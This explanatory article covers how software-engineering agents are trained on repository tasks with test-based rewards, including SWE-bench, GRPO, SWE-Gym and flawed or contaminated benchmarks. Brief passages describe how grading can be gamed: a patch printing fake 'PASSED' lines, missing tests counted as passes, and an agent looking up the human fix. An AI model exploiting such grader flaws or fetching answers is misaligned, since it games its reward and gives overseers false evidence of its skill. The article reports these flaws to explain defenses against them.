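# Training Software-Engineering Agents by Reinforcement Learning on Test Results: The Shortage of Runnable Tasks and the Responses to It

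## Background: repository tasks, tests as reward, and policy gradients

A software-engineering agent is a large language model that runs commands and edits files in a code repository, the collection of files that makes up a software project. Researchers can train such an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The agent tries to repair a fault, and a computer runs the project's automated tests on the changed code. The training procedure then raises the probability of the agent's choices if the tests passed and lowers it if they failed. Nobody has to write a sample solution or grade the attempt by hand.

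The method needs runnable tasks, which are repository tasks that come with installed software and executable tests for judging a solution. These were scarce at first because an old bug fix usually runs only with the library versions of its time, and someone has to identify and install those versions. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* that the first large training set for this work, the SWE-bench training split, had recorded solutions but no installed software and no working tests.

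### From issue to verdict

Most repository tasks come from GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss code. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an issue, a ticket describing the problem. A developer with a fix submits a pull request, a set of code changes that the project's maintainers can merge into the official version. The changes take the form of a patch, a text file that lists the lines to remove and add.

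In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this public record into a test for language models. They gathered about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. In each pull request, the changes to test files became the tests for the task, and the remaining changes became the reference patch (also called the gold or oracle patch), which is the code change that human developers merged to resolve the issue.

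To check each candidate, Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests once without the reference patch and once with it. A fail-to-pass test fails without the patch and passes with it, so it indicates whether a solution fixes the issue. A pass-to-pass test passes both times and is used to detect new faults. They discarded any candidate that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install and run, which cut 11,407 candidates to 2,294 tasks. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

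One of these tasks concerns Sphinx, a program that generates documentation from code. The issue reports that a Sphinx extension formats the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when the user turns on the `napoleon_use_param` setting. Jimenez and colleagues gave SWE-Llama, a model they had fine-tuned, the issue and the full text of the files that the reference patch edits. The input was 20,882 tokens (word fragments) long. SWE-Llama patched the correct function, but its version behaves as if the setting were always on, while the reference patch checks the setting first.

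The grading script resets the repository to its state before the pull request, installs the software, adds the tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. One of the Sphinx tests generates documentation with the setting off and compares it with the expected text. SWE-Llama's code produced the wrong text, so the task counted as unsolved.

A solution succeeds only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, and a test that yields no result counts as a failure. A patch that fixes the issue but breaks one old feature therefore scores zero, the same as a patch that changes nothing. The model sees the issue and the code but not the tests. Claude 2, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried in 2023, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

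### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Some of the 2,294 tasks were unfair because their issue texts were vague or their tests rejected correct fixes. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page where the research institute Epoch AI documents its own runs of the benchmark, 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three developers per task, and 500 tasks remained. The subset became the standard measure of software-engineering agents.

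As of late 2026, SWE-bench Verified can no longer separate the best models. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, where all but a few entries use the same simple tools, Claude Opus 5 ranks first at 97.0% as of September 1, 2026, and nine other models score 92% or higher. Vals AI has archived the benchmark and does not run it on new models.

OpenAI had already given up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, when the top score was about 81%. The company gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). One was that many of the remaining tasks had bad tests. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, for the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The issue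 never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another task, the tests cover three issues, but the task description covers only one.

The other reason was contamination. The projects and their fixes are public, so models had been trained on the answers. Given a fragment of one issue from the web framework Django, GPT-5.2 returned the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced an issue and its reference patch from little more than the task's ID.

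These findings make the later scores look odd. OpenAI called the roughly 82 flawed tasks in the audit extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Better models may be better at guessing what a maintainer would name a function, and the reviewers may have been too harsh on some tasks (Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of tasks were faulty, against at least 16% on OpenAI's count). Still, memorization of the published fixes is probably part of the explanation.

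Finding a replacement has been hard. OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but later estimated in its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard deserves trust unless it publishes its audit results and checks for leaked answers.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified from 2024 and 2025 are therefore little evidence of what agents can do now, and comparisons between unrelated models from that time are unreliable. Comparing one model before and after training is more reliable, since both versions start with the same memorized material from the test projects. Even then, training might make the model better at using what it has memorized.

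### The agent in its container

SWE-Llama wrote its patch in one step without running anything, whereas an agent works in several steps inside a container, an isolated software package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The container holds the task's environment, which consists of the repository snapshot and its dependencies (the other software the project relies on). A computer can start any number of identical copies of the container, so every attempt begins from the same state and an agent that deletes the wrong file does no lasting damage.

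The harness, also called the scaffold, is the program that gives the model tools, runs its commands and returns the output. In Epoch AI's harness, the main tools are a shell, which accepts typed commands, and a text editor. An agent might search the repository for a function that the issue names, open the file, write a short script that reproduces the bug, change a few lines and run the script again. It submits its changes when it judges the issue fixed. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including every action and every output the agent saw. Sampling one trajectory from the current model is called a rollout. The successful trajectories that Pan and colleagues collected from two commercial models averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens.

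Small choices in this set-up change the results. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes all project history after the date of the issue, because an agent could otherwise look up the human fix. The same precaution matters in training, where rewarding an agent for looking up the fix would make it do so more often. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026, so a score reflects the harness as well as the model.

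### Imitation, rejection fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

There are three main ways to train a model on repository tasks, and they make different demands on the tasks.

Imitation uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce examples token by token. The examples can be reference patches or trajectories from a stronger model. Imitation needs no tests, so researchers can use it even when the code in a dataset can't be run. But reference patches show only the final change and leave out the searching and failed experiments that led a developer to it.

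In rejection fine-tuning, researchers sample a model's attempts at many tasks, run the tests on each attempt, and use the trajectories that pass for supervised fine-tuning. This requires runnable tasks, but the tests serve only as a filter, so failed attempts have no effect on the model.

Reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts. It usually relies on a policy gradient, a training method that raises the probability of actions from attempts that scored above a baseline and lowers the probability of actions from the rest. "Policy" means the model seen as a rule for choosing the next action. The updated model then produces new attempts, and training continues on those.

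*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the policy-gradient method that most of this field builds on, describes imitation, rejection fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with one formula. Each token in the training data contributes a gradient that makes that token more likely, multiplied by a coefficient. In imitation, the coefficient is 1 for every token. In rejection fine-tuning, it is a fixed positive number for tokens in correct attempts and zero for tokens in wrong ones. In reinforcement learning, it depends on the score and can be negative.

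The same work compared the methods on a small mathematics model. Rejection fine-tuning worked better on fresh samples from the current model than on samples from the starting model. The two performed equally well at first, but a gap opened later as the current model moved away from the starting one. Reinforcement learning, which also penalizes wrong answers, beat both. The ranking may not hold for agents that work for dozens of turns, because the comparison used maths questions with short answers.

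*DeepSeekMath* also reports that reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer correct more often but did not improve pass@k, the share of tasks solved by at least one of *k* attempts. Training seemed to make the model more reliable on questions it could already solve occasionally, without enabling it to solve new ones. *DeepSeekMath* suggests this may be because the training questions came from the set already used in fine-tuning and the sampling method was simple.

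### Many actions, one reward

A repository task requires a sequence of decisions, each of which depends on the result of the previous one, whereas a maths question requires only a single answer. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) describes this sequence as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting with incomplete information. The model has four main parts here.

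- The state is everything in the container: files, source code and running processes. Most of it stays hidden from the agent.
- An action is a command that the model writes, often with some reasoning before it.
- An observation is the output of that command, including any error messages. The very first observation is the text of the issue.
- The reward is zero after every action except the last. At the end it is 1 if the final patch passes the tests and 0 if it does not.

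The agent chooses each action based on the history, the list of all actions and observations so far. The model writes an action one token at a time, so the action's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training can therefore adjust the probability of an action by adjusting the probabilities of its tokens.

A single reward for a whole attempt doesn't show which actions helped. Suppose an agent finds the faulty function in turn 4, wastes turns 5 to 12 on a false lead and fixes the bug in turn 19. The wasted turns get the same reward of 1 as the useful ones. In a failed attempt, even a good search gets 0. Useful actions turn up more often in successes than in failures, but this difference only appears across many attempts, and each attempt takes a running container and thousands of tokens. Some tests also give different results on different runs of the same code, which adds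 noise to the reward.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

A policy gradient needs a baseline because a reward of 1 means little by itself. Success is much more informative on a task that the model nearly always fails than on one it nearly always solves. The advantage of an attempt or action is its score minus the baseline.

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict the expected reward. That model is typically about as large as the first, which makes it expensive. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method from *DeepSeekMath*, does without it. GRPO samples a group of several attempts at the same task and uses their mean reward as the baseline. The advantage of attempt *i* is

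Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and every token in the attempt receives this same value.

Take a group of ten attempts, the size that Golubev and colleagues use, and suppose that three pass. The mean reward is 0.3. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.458. Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.3) / 0.458, about +1.53, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.3) / 0.458, about −0.65. The three large positive values and the seven small negative ones add up to zero. (This follows the definition in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the number of attempts inside the square root. Dividing by one less than that number gives about +1.45 and −0.62.)

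| Passes out of ten | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.00 | −0.33 |
| 3 | +1.53 | −0.65 |
| 5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 9 | +0.33 | −3.00 |
| 10 | 0 | – |

A lone success among ten attempts has a large effect on the policy update, and so does a lone failure. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on tasks where nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail. If a faulty test caused the lone success or failure, this large effect comes from a mistaken reward.

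After computing the advantages, GRPO divides each token's probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that made the attempt. Once this ratio is far enough from 1 in the direction the advantage favors, the token stops contributing to the update. This "clipping" limits how much one group of attempts can change the model. The original version also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. Later work on long tasks changed several of these details.

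The first and last rows of the table matter most for software engineering. If all ten attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens if all ten pass. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, about 60% of ten-attempt groups contain no success. At a 1% success rate, about 90% contain none. The computing time spent on those groups is wasted. The tasks in a useful training set therefore have to be runnable and also of the right difficulty for the model, and the right difficulty changes as the model improves.

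### Programming problems that are easy to run

Researchers first trained language models on execution feedback using self-contained programming problems, like those in coding competitions. CodeRL (Salesforce, 2022) rewarded a model according to whether its program compiled, ran and passed the problem's unit tests. RLEF (Meta, 2024) also showed the model the results of a failed attempt, so that it could revise its program over a few turns before the final evaluation.

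Both could largely take running code for granted. Running and checking a competition program typically requires only a standard language installation, some inputs and the expected outputs, and one set-up works for thousands of problems. SWE-bench codebases average 438,000 lines, and each release of a project may need different versions of Python and of libraries. Jimenez and colleagues read each project's code and contributor guides to work out by hand the Python version, dependencies and installation command for every release in their test tasks.

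## The SWE-bench training split: 19,008 tasks with nothing to run

That manual work covered only the tasks for testing models. For training, Jimenez and colleagues gathered a second, much larger set, the SWE-bench training split. It consists of 19,008 issue and pull request pairs from 37 popular Python projects. None of the 12 test projects is included, so a model can't train on the projects it will be tested on.

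Jimenez and colleagues also included pull requests in the training split that changed no test files, which they had excluded from the test set. This made the split larger and did no harm at the time, because they wanted the data for supervised fine-tuning. It became a problem when researchers wanted to use tests as a reward, since a pull request that adds no test usually leaves no way to check whether its issue is fixed.

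### What a record holds

A SWE-bench record is a set of text fields. It names the repository and the base commit, which is the saved state of the code just before the pull request. It also contains the issue text, the reference patch, any changes to test files, the date, and comments posted before the first commit of the fix. The record doesn't include the code itself, but Jimenez and colleagues published copies of the repositories, so anyone can download the code at the base commit.

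Records in the test set also list the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. Making these lists requires running the tests, which nobody did for the training split. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) divides a repository task into a context (the issue, the snapshot and the reference patch) and an environment (the installed project, the test commands and the scoring scripts). The training split has only the context. Each record in *SWE rebench V2*, a newer runnable dataset on Hugging Face, also has a container image name, an installation configuration and both lists of tests.

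The developer's intermediate steps are missing too, as Pan and colleagues point out, but a model can still learn a good deal from such records. It can learn to write patches by imitating the human ones, and to identify the files an issue is likely to concern, because each reference patch names the files it changes. Researchers can also reward a model when its patch resembles the reference patch, without running either one. But a model can't learn from the records how to react to a failed command, because they contain none. The records also show only one solution per issue, so a model trained by imitation gets no credit for a different patch that works equally well.

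### SWE-Llama

Jimenez and colleagues used the split to train SWE-Llama, the model that failed the Sphinx task described earlier. They started from the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of CodeLlama-Python, an open model for code. CodeLlama was the only open model at the time that could read long enough inputs, but without further training it could not follow the instructions for editing a repository and typically produced placeholder text or unrelated code.

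Each training example had a prompt and a target. The prompt contained instructions, the issue text and the full text of the files that the reference patch edits. The target was the reference patch. The model card, princeton-nlp's *SWE-Llama-13b*, describes the objective as generating patches conditioned on the issue and the code. The standard loss for this objective, meaning the number that training tries to reduce, is

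L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and yₜ is the *t*-th token of the reference patch. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token the developer wrote, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The sum covers only the patch, so how well the model predicts the issue or the existing code doesn't affect the loss.

This loss gives every patch token the same weight, so a model can predict nearly all of a patch well, miss the one condition that makes the fix correct, and still have a low loss. SWE-Llama made this kind of error in the Sphinx task, where it changed the right function but left out the check of the setting.

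Memory was the main constraint, so Jimenez and colleagues used a method called LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's attention layers and leaves the original weights unchanged. They also dropped every example longer than 30,000 tokens, which left about 10,000 of the 19,008. The dropped examples had large files or many files, so SWE-Llama was trained on fewer of the extensive changes common in big projects. The larger version trained for 47 hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

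When the prompt contained exactly the files that the reference patch edits, the larger SWE-Llama solved 3.97% of the test tasks, the smaller one solved 3.01%, and Claude 2 solved 4.80%. Imitation had therefore brought a fairly small open model close to the best commercial model in the comparison. Claude 2 solved only 42% of the tasks that the larger SWE-Llama solved, so the two models also had different strengths.

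In practice, nobody knows in advance which files a fix will change, so Jimenez and colleagues also tested the models with files chosen by BM25, a standard search method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. The best score of each SWE-Llama version fell to 0.70%.

### The habit of editing every file

Part of this drop has a simple explanation, which is that the search often missed the files that needed changing. Allowing a longer prompt brought in more of them, but the scores got worse:

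| Length limit for the retrieved files | Tasks with all needed files in the prompt | Claude 2 | SWE-Llama 13b | SWE-Llama 7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 tokens | 26.1% | 1.96% | 0.70% | 0.70% |
| 27,000 tokens | 39.8% | 1.87% | 0.48% | 0.31% |
| 50,000 tokens | 45.9% | 1.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Unnecessary files seem to have hurt SWE-Llama much more than Claude 2, based on a rough calculation that separates their effect from that of missing files. If the larger SWE-Llama solved 3.97% of the tasks for which it had all the needed files, and no others, it would score about 1.0% at the shortest prompt limit, 1.6% at the middle one and 1.8% at the longest. Its actual scores were lower at every limit, and the gap grew as more files were included. The same calculation for Claude 2 gives 1.3%, 1.9% and 2.2%. Its actual results were better than this with short prompts and clearly worse only with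 the longest. The calculation assumes that tasks with easily found files are as hard as the rest, which may not be true.

Jimenez and colleagues suspect that this happened because SWE-Llama had learned to edit every file in its prompt. They had built the prompts for its roughly 10,000 training examples from only the files that each reference patch changed, so no example could teach the model which files to leave alone. With retrieved files, most of the prompt may be irrelevant, and a single unnecessary edit can break a pass-to-pass test. Length may also have contributed, because SWE-Llama had never trained on an input above 30,000 tokens.

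This fault came from how the prompts were built. Researchers could have avoided it without running any code by mixing irrelevant files into the training prompts, for instance by running the same search on the training tasks. *SWE-Fixer* (2025) instead trained open models on two separate subtasks, finding the files to change and then editing them.

SWE-Llama also wrote patches that were too short, a weakness that is harder to trace to the prompts. Even with ideal files, the larger SWE-Llama's patches added 1.6 lines on average, while the human patches for the same tasks added 10.0. Claude 2's patches added 4.2 lines, compared with 12.0 for the human patches, so short patches were a common failing of models at the time. Surprisingly, training on thousands of complete human patches did not fix this. SWE-Llama's training did not include running the tests, which would have shown that many of these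 small edits were not enough.

### Why an old snapshot is hard to run

Using tests as a reward requires installing each old snapshot so that it works today. Sphinx 3.2.1, a 2020 version of the documentation generator, is an example of how this can fail.

Sphinx depends on Jinja2, a library that fills in text templates. Old Sphinx versions set no upper limit on the Jinja2 version, so pip, the standard Python installer, picks a recent one. Jinja2 has since removed `environmentfilter`, a function that old Sphinx versions import. Kiilerich (2022), in *setup*, a code change for another project, reports that Sphinx 3.0.4 stops with an import error. Van Kemenade and Olko (2022), in *bpo-47138*, fixed the Python project's own documentation, which used Sphinx 3.2.1, by "pinning" Jinja2, which means telling the installer to use one exact version, in this case 3.0.3.

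Chromium's *requirements oldest sphinx*, a copy of a file from the Python project, notes that Sphinx 3.2 is also incompatible with newer versions of the libraries docutils and MarkupSafe. The file pins every package that Sphinx needs. One of them, sphinxcontrib-applehelp, began to require Sphinx 5 in an update numbered as a minor fix. That update broke the automatic checks of at least one other project, whose developers recorded the repair in GitHub's *Build* commit.

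A conflict like this makes a training task look useless even when the issue and the fix are good. Sphinx crashes on import, so every test fails with or without the reference patch, and the task has no fail-to-pass test. Even the hand-made SWE-bench set-up had this gap. In late 2024, about a year after the benchmark's release, a user reported that it did not pin the Jinja2 version for Sphinx (Ecosyste.ms, *princeton-nlp/SWE-bench issues and pull requests*).

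An installer can avoid many such conflicts by ignoring packages released after the date of the pull request, but several other obstacles remain.

- **The language version.** Python drops old features over time. Python 3.10, for example, removed several names from a standard module that older code imports. On GitHub's *Issues* page for SWE-bench, a user complained in May 2024 of struggling to run early versions of astropy, sympy and scipy.
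- **System libraries.** Scientific packages such as scipy contain parts in C or Fortran. If no ready-made build exists for the chosen Python version, the installer has to compile them, which takes a compiler and libraries that pip does not supply.
- **Commands.** Pan and colleagues note that Python has no universal way to install a package. The instructions may be in a requirements file, in the scripts for a project's automatic checks or in its documentation. Projects also start their tests in different ways.
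- **Unstable tests.** A test can be unstable because it depends on the network, the clock or random numbers. Results also vary between machines. Epoch AI uses only 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the ones it has validated on its own infrastructure.

After the tests have run, a program has to work out which ones passed. Test tools print their results in different formats, so Jimenez and colleagues wrote separate parsers for different repositories. Comments in the current grading code, published in SWE-bench's *Harness API*, describe some of the ways this can fail. For several JavaScript projects, the program treats a test that is missing from the output as passed. If the browser that runs the tests fails to start, every test is missing, so without an extra check the task would count as solved. A patch can also print its own lines with the word "PASSED", so the program compares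 the printed results with the exit code, a number that the test command returns when it finishes. Such errors distort benchmark scores, and in reinforcement learning they also reward the wrong behavior.

### Why test sets received environments first

In 2023 it made sense to prepare environments for the test tasks and leave the training tasks as text. A benchmark needs a way to judge solutions, but it can be small. Training by imitation benefits from as many examples as possible and doesn't require judging solutions.

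Making even the test tasks runnable took a lot of work. Jimenez and colleagues found that a separate set-up for each task installed most reliably but took too much manual work, while a single set-up per repository failed on older versions. They settled on one set-up per release. Even then, about half of the candidate tasks typically failed to install or run, and further checks removed more. Only 187 of 645 candidates from Sphinx survived, and about 20% of candidates overall. At that overall rate, the training split would yield about 3,800 runnable tasks, and probably fewer, because many of its pull requests may have no tests.

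Later maintenance also went to the evaluation sets. The maintainers pinned package versions for the test projects and a small development set, according to a copy of the software's change history at Safety CLI. In May 2024, a user was still asking on the project's GitHub page whether the training set could be evaluated.

Preparing tasks by hand works best when many of them share a set-up. SWE-bench has about 190 test tasks per repository, and Pan and colleagues later prepared 2,438 training tasks from only 11 repositories, with about 200 hours of manual work. When a training set draws on thousands of projects, almost every task brings a new installation problem. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) still lists the manual effort of filtering, verifying and packaging real issues as an obstacle to better training data.

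Much larger runnable sets now exist. *daVinci-Env* (2026) presents 45,300 runnable tasks from 12,800 repositories, which would be impractical to prepare by hand. But automation can introduce errors. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which describes another large automatic collection, acknowledges that some of its environments are faulty and can add noise to the reward. The SWE-bench website now recommends the SWE-smith dataset for training agents.

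## SWE-Gym: 2,438 runnable tasks prepared largely by hand

Pan and colleagues built a training set, SWE-Gym, by installing old versions of real projects until their tests ran, as Jimenez and colleagues had done for a test set. SWE-Gym contains 2,438 runnable Python tasks from 11 repositories. None of these repositories is in SWE-bench, so researchers can train a model on SWE-Gym and test it on SWE-bench Verified.

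### From 358 repositories to 11

Pan and colleagues first searched GitHub for established Python projects and found 358 repositories that met their minimums for stars (bookmarks from users), pull requests and contributors. They used SWE-bench's extraction script to turn these into 64,689 tasks, more than three times as many as in the SWE-bench training split. Like that split, this collection, called SWE-Gym Raw, has no installed software and no validated tests.

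For the runnable set, Pan and colleagues chose 11 repositories with many tasks each. Like Jimenez and colleagues, they set up the software version by version, using scripts to help identify each task's version. They configured the dependencies by hand from the files in each repository snapshot. They then ran the tests with and without the reference patch and kept the tasks where the patch made more tests pass.

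This took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 CPU core hours, and the finished container images take up 6 TB. That is only about five minutes of human work and 2.5 GB per task, but about 18 hours of human work per repository. At that rate, preparing all 358 repositories would take roughly 6,500 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

The alternative at the time was to run one general installation script on everything and discard whatever failed, which gave a team at the cloud company Nebius 6,415 tasks. Pan and colleagues argue that such a set is biased against projects with complicated dependencies, which manual setup can include. However, SWE-Gym's use of only 11 repositories creates another bias. Nearly a third of its tasks come from pandas, a data analysis library, and about 1% from bokeh, a plotting library.

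The tasks also seem harder than those in SWE-bench. The average reference patch edits about 70 lines, compared with 33 in SWE-bench, and models solve fewer of the tasks. For quick experiments, Pan and colleagues picked out 230 easier tasks, each with a reference patch that edits a single file, and called this subset SWE-Gym Lite.

### Fine-tuning on 491 successes

Pan and colleagues trained their agents only by rejection fine-tuning, using SWE-Gym's tests to filter out failed attempts, although the tests could also have supplied the reward for a policy gradient. In the main experiment, two stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated the attempts, so the method was close to imitation. Both models worked in OpenHands, a general-purpose harness with a shell and a file editor.

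The two models produced 491 successful trajectories and more than 5,500 failed ones. Claude solved 67 of the 230 easier tasks in a single run, while GPT-4o solved 19 with the same limit on turns. But Claude was run only once, and GPT-4o produced 424 of the 491 successes. The successful trajectories cover just 294 tasks, or 12% of SWE-Gym. Their mix of projects also differs from that of the full set, with only 14% coming from pandas and nearly a third from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing.

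Pan and colleagues used these trajectories to fine-tune three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for code, and tested each size in OpenHands before and after. They counted an attempt as stuck in a loop if the agent repeated the same action three times in a row.

| Model size (parameters) | Solved before | Solved after | Stuck in a loop before | Stuck in a loop after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.8% | 10.6% | 39.6% | 21.0% |
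| 14 billion | 4.0% | 16.4% | 32.1% | 21.3% |
| 32 billion | 7.0% | 20.6% | 29.4% | 23.8% |

These results are for SWE-bench Verified. Less looping probably explains only part of the largest model's improvement, since its loop rate fell by 5.6 percentage points while its score rose by 13.6. The model also became slightly more likely to finish without editing any code, with the rate rising from 9.5% to 13.8% of attempts.

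SWE-Llama, trained on about 10,000 reference patches, scored at most 1.4% on the same benchmark. Part of the difference comes from the newer base model and the harness, since the largest Qwen model scored 7.0% with no extra training. But training on a few hundred whole repair attempts nearly tripled that score.

### The limit on sampling

Pan and colleagues stopped at 491 trajectories because of their computing budget. An attempt with a leading commercial model usually cost a dollar or more, and most attempts failed. To find out whether more data would have helped, they trained models on a quarter and on half of the trajectories. The largest model's score rose with each increase, with no sign of leveling off. When the number of trajectories was held equal, keeping only one success per task made little difference to the score. They concluded that the number and variety of tasks were not yet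 limiting the agent's performance, and that sampling more attempts would improve it.

Later work supports the claim that more trajectories help. In *Skywork-SWE*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model on 8,209 successful trajectories, again in OpenHands, and reached 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified. A chart in the paper shows the score still rising at that point. But their tasks came from 2,531 repositories, and they criticize SWE-Gym for covering so few. Their result therefore doesn't show how much the score would have risen with more sampling from SWE-Gym's 11 repositories.

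### Training a model on its own successes

Stronger teachers are expensive, and a model that learns only from them may never surpass them. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to improve the fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model by training on its own successful attempts. The model attempted every task in SWE-Gym six times, and 868 attempts passed, or about 6%. They then fine-tuned the original Qwen model on these 868 trajectories and the 491 from GPT-4o and Claude.

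Adding correct solutions to the training data made the model much worse. The new model solved 8.7% of SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 easier test tasks, while the model trained on the 491 trajectories alone solved 15.3%.

Pan and colleagues did not establish why. One possible reason is that rejection fine-tuning reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including wasted steps, which are probably common in a weak model's successes. Another is that a weak model mostly succeeds on easy tasks, so it learns little about hard ones from its own successes. Pan and colleagues suggested trying a stronger base model or a policy-gradient method such as PPO. Later projects, including the Nebius agent and DeepSWE, did train agents successfully on their own attempts.

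Self-training worked slightly better in MoatlessTools, a harness whose fixed stages leave the model less to plan. Without any training, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 19.0% of SWE-bench Lite there, compared with 3.0% in OpenHands. In each round of self-training, the model made 30 attempts at every task in SWE-Gym Lite, and Pan and colleagues fine-tuned it on the successful ones. After two rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had improved from 7.0% to 10.0%. The 32-billion-parameter model went from 19.0% to 19.7%, a gain of two tasks out of 300, which could easily be chance.

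The MoatlessTools experiments also show how strongly a model's successes concentrate on easy tasks. In one set, the smaller model's 172 successful attempts came from only 36 tasks. Pan and colleagues tried limiting the number of successes per task in the training data. With a limit of two, the model trained on 62 trajectories and solved 9.7% of the test tasks, compared with 9.3% when it trained on all 172. The extra 110 trajectories brought no measurable improvement. However, a limit of three gave a lower score than either (7.7%), so these small differences are noisy.

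### A verifier that chooses among attempts

Pan and colleagues trained a verifier on the trajectories that had failed to improve the agent. The verifier is a second model that reads the issue and an agent's whole trajectory and estimates how likely it is that the attempt succeeded. The agent can then try a task several times and submit the attempt with the highest estimate.

The verifier was another copy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its training data consisted of 1,318 successful and 1,318 failed trajectories, some from GPT-4o and Claude and some from the fine-tuned agent, each with the label "yes" or "no" according to the tests. The score of a new attempt is

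r = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the verifier gives to the two answers. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the score is 0.75.

With one attempt per task, the agent solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified. It solved 29.8% when the verifier chose among 8 attempts and 32.0% with 16, the highest score at the time for a system with public model weights. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct for 42.8% of the tasks (the agent's pass@16), so the verifier achieved about half of the improvement that perfect selection would have given.

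A verifier trained only on GPT-4o and Claude trajectories plateaued at about 22%, probably because its training data lacked the kinds of mistakes that the Qwen agent makes. Training only on the agent's own trajectories worked better, and combining the two worked best. Unlike rejection fine-tuning, verifier training also uses failed attempts, which are by far the most common result of sampling.

The approach also worked with stronger agents. *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Xingyao Wang, 2025) describes a successor that raised an OpenHands agent from 60.6% to 66.4% with five attempts per task. Its training trajectories came from SWE-Gym, according to the model card from OpenHands (2025). The successor was trained to predict a value for every action. The last action's target is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, and each earlier action's target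 is 0.99 times that of the next one. An action ten steps before a successful end has a target of about 0.90. Within a successful attempt, the target depends only on how close an action is to the end, so a wasted late step gets more credit than a useful early one.

### Later uses

SWE-Gym soon became a common source of training data. Xingyao Wang, a lead author of SWE-Gym, used the same recipe on a wider range of repositories to train OpenHands LM, which Wang reports reached 37.2% on SWE-bench Verified (*Introducing OpenHands LM 32B*). NVIDIA used issue texts from SWE-Gym to build a set of fine-tuning trajectories, *Nemotron SWE v1* (2025). Wang and Jiayi Pan, another SWE-Gym author, also worked with Cao, Hegde and colleagues on *SkyRL-v0*, which used reinforcement learning on about 300 examples to raise a 7-billion-parameter OpenHands agent from 11.0% to 14.6%.

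By late 2026, newer base models had improved on the old ones by far more than any of this training had. Qwen3.5-9B, less than a third the size of the model Pan and colleagues fine-tuned, solves 57.2% of a 397-task portion of SWE-bench Verified with no additional training. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this model to study a weakness that the manual preparation had left in SWE-Gym.

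### Tests that reject correct fixes

Validating a task with its reference patch shows that one solution can earn the reward, but the tests may still reject other correct solutions, as in SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues had two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, examine every check in the fail-to-pass tests. When a check looked unfair, the models wrote a different fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 55% had a test that rejected a reasonable fix.

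One such task comes from moto. The issue reports that removing a nonexistent permission raises no error and names the type of error that Amazon's service raises. The test also checks for the exact error message, which is not in the issue. Qwen3.5-9B failed all eight attempts. After Zhang and colleagues added a sentence with the message, it succeeded in seven of eight.

The 55% figure may be somewhat too high, because it depends on what the AI models considered reasonable. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the suspicious checks without knowing the verdicts, and they agreed that in 33 of them neither the issue nor the code specified the detail the check required. But the general pattern also appears in human labels from Wang, Xu and He's *PAIChecker* (2026). Flawed tasks are especially common among tasks that a model never solves, so researchers who sort tasks by success rate may mistake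 tasks with bad tests for difficult ones.

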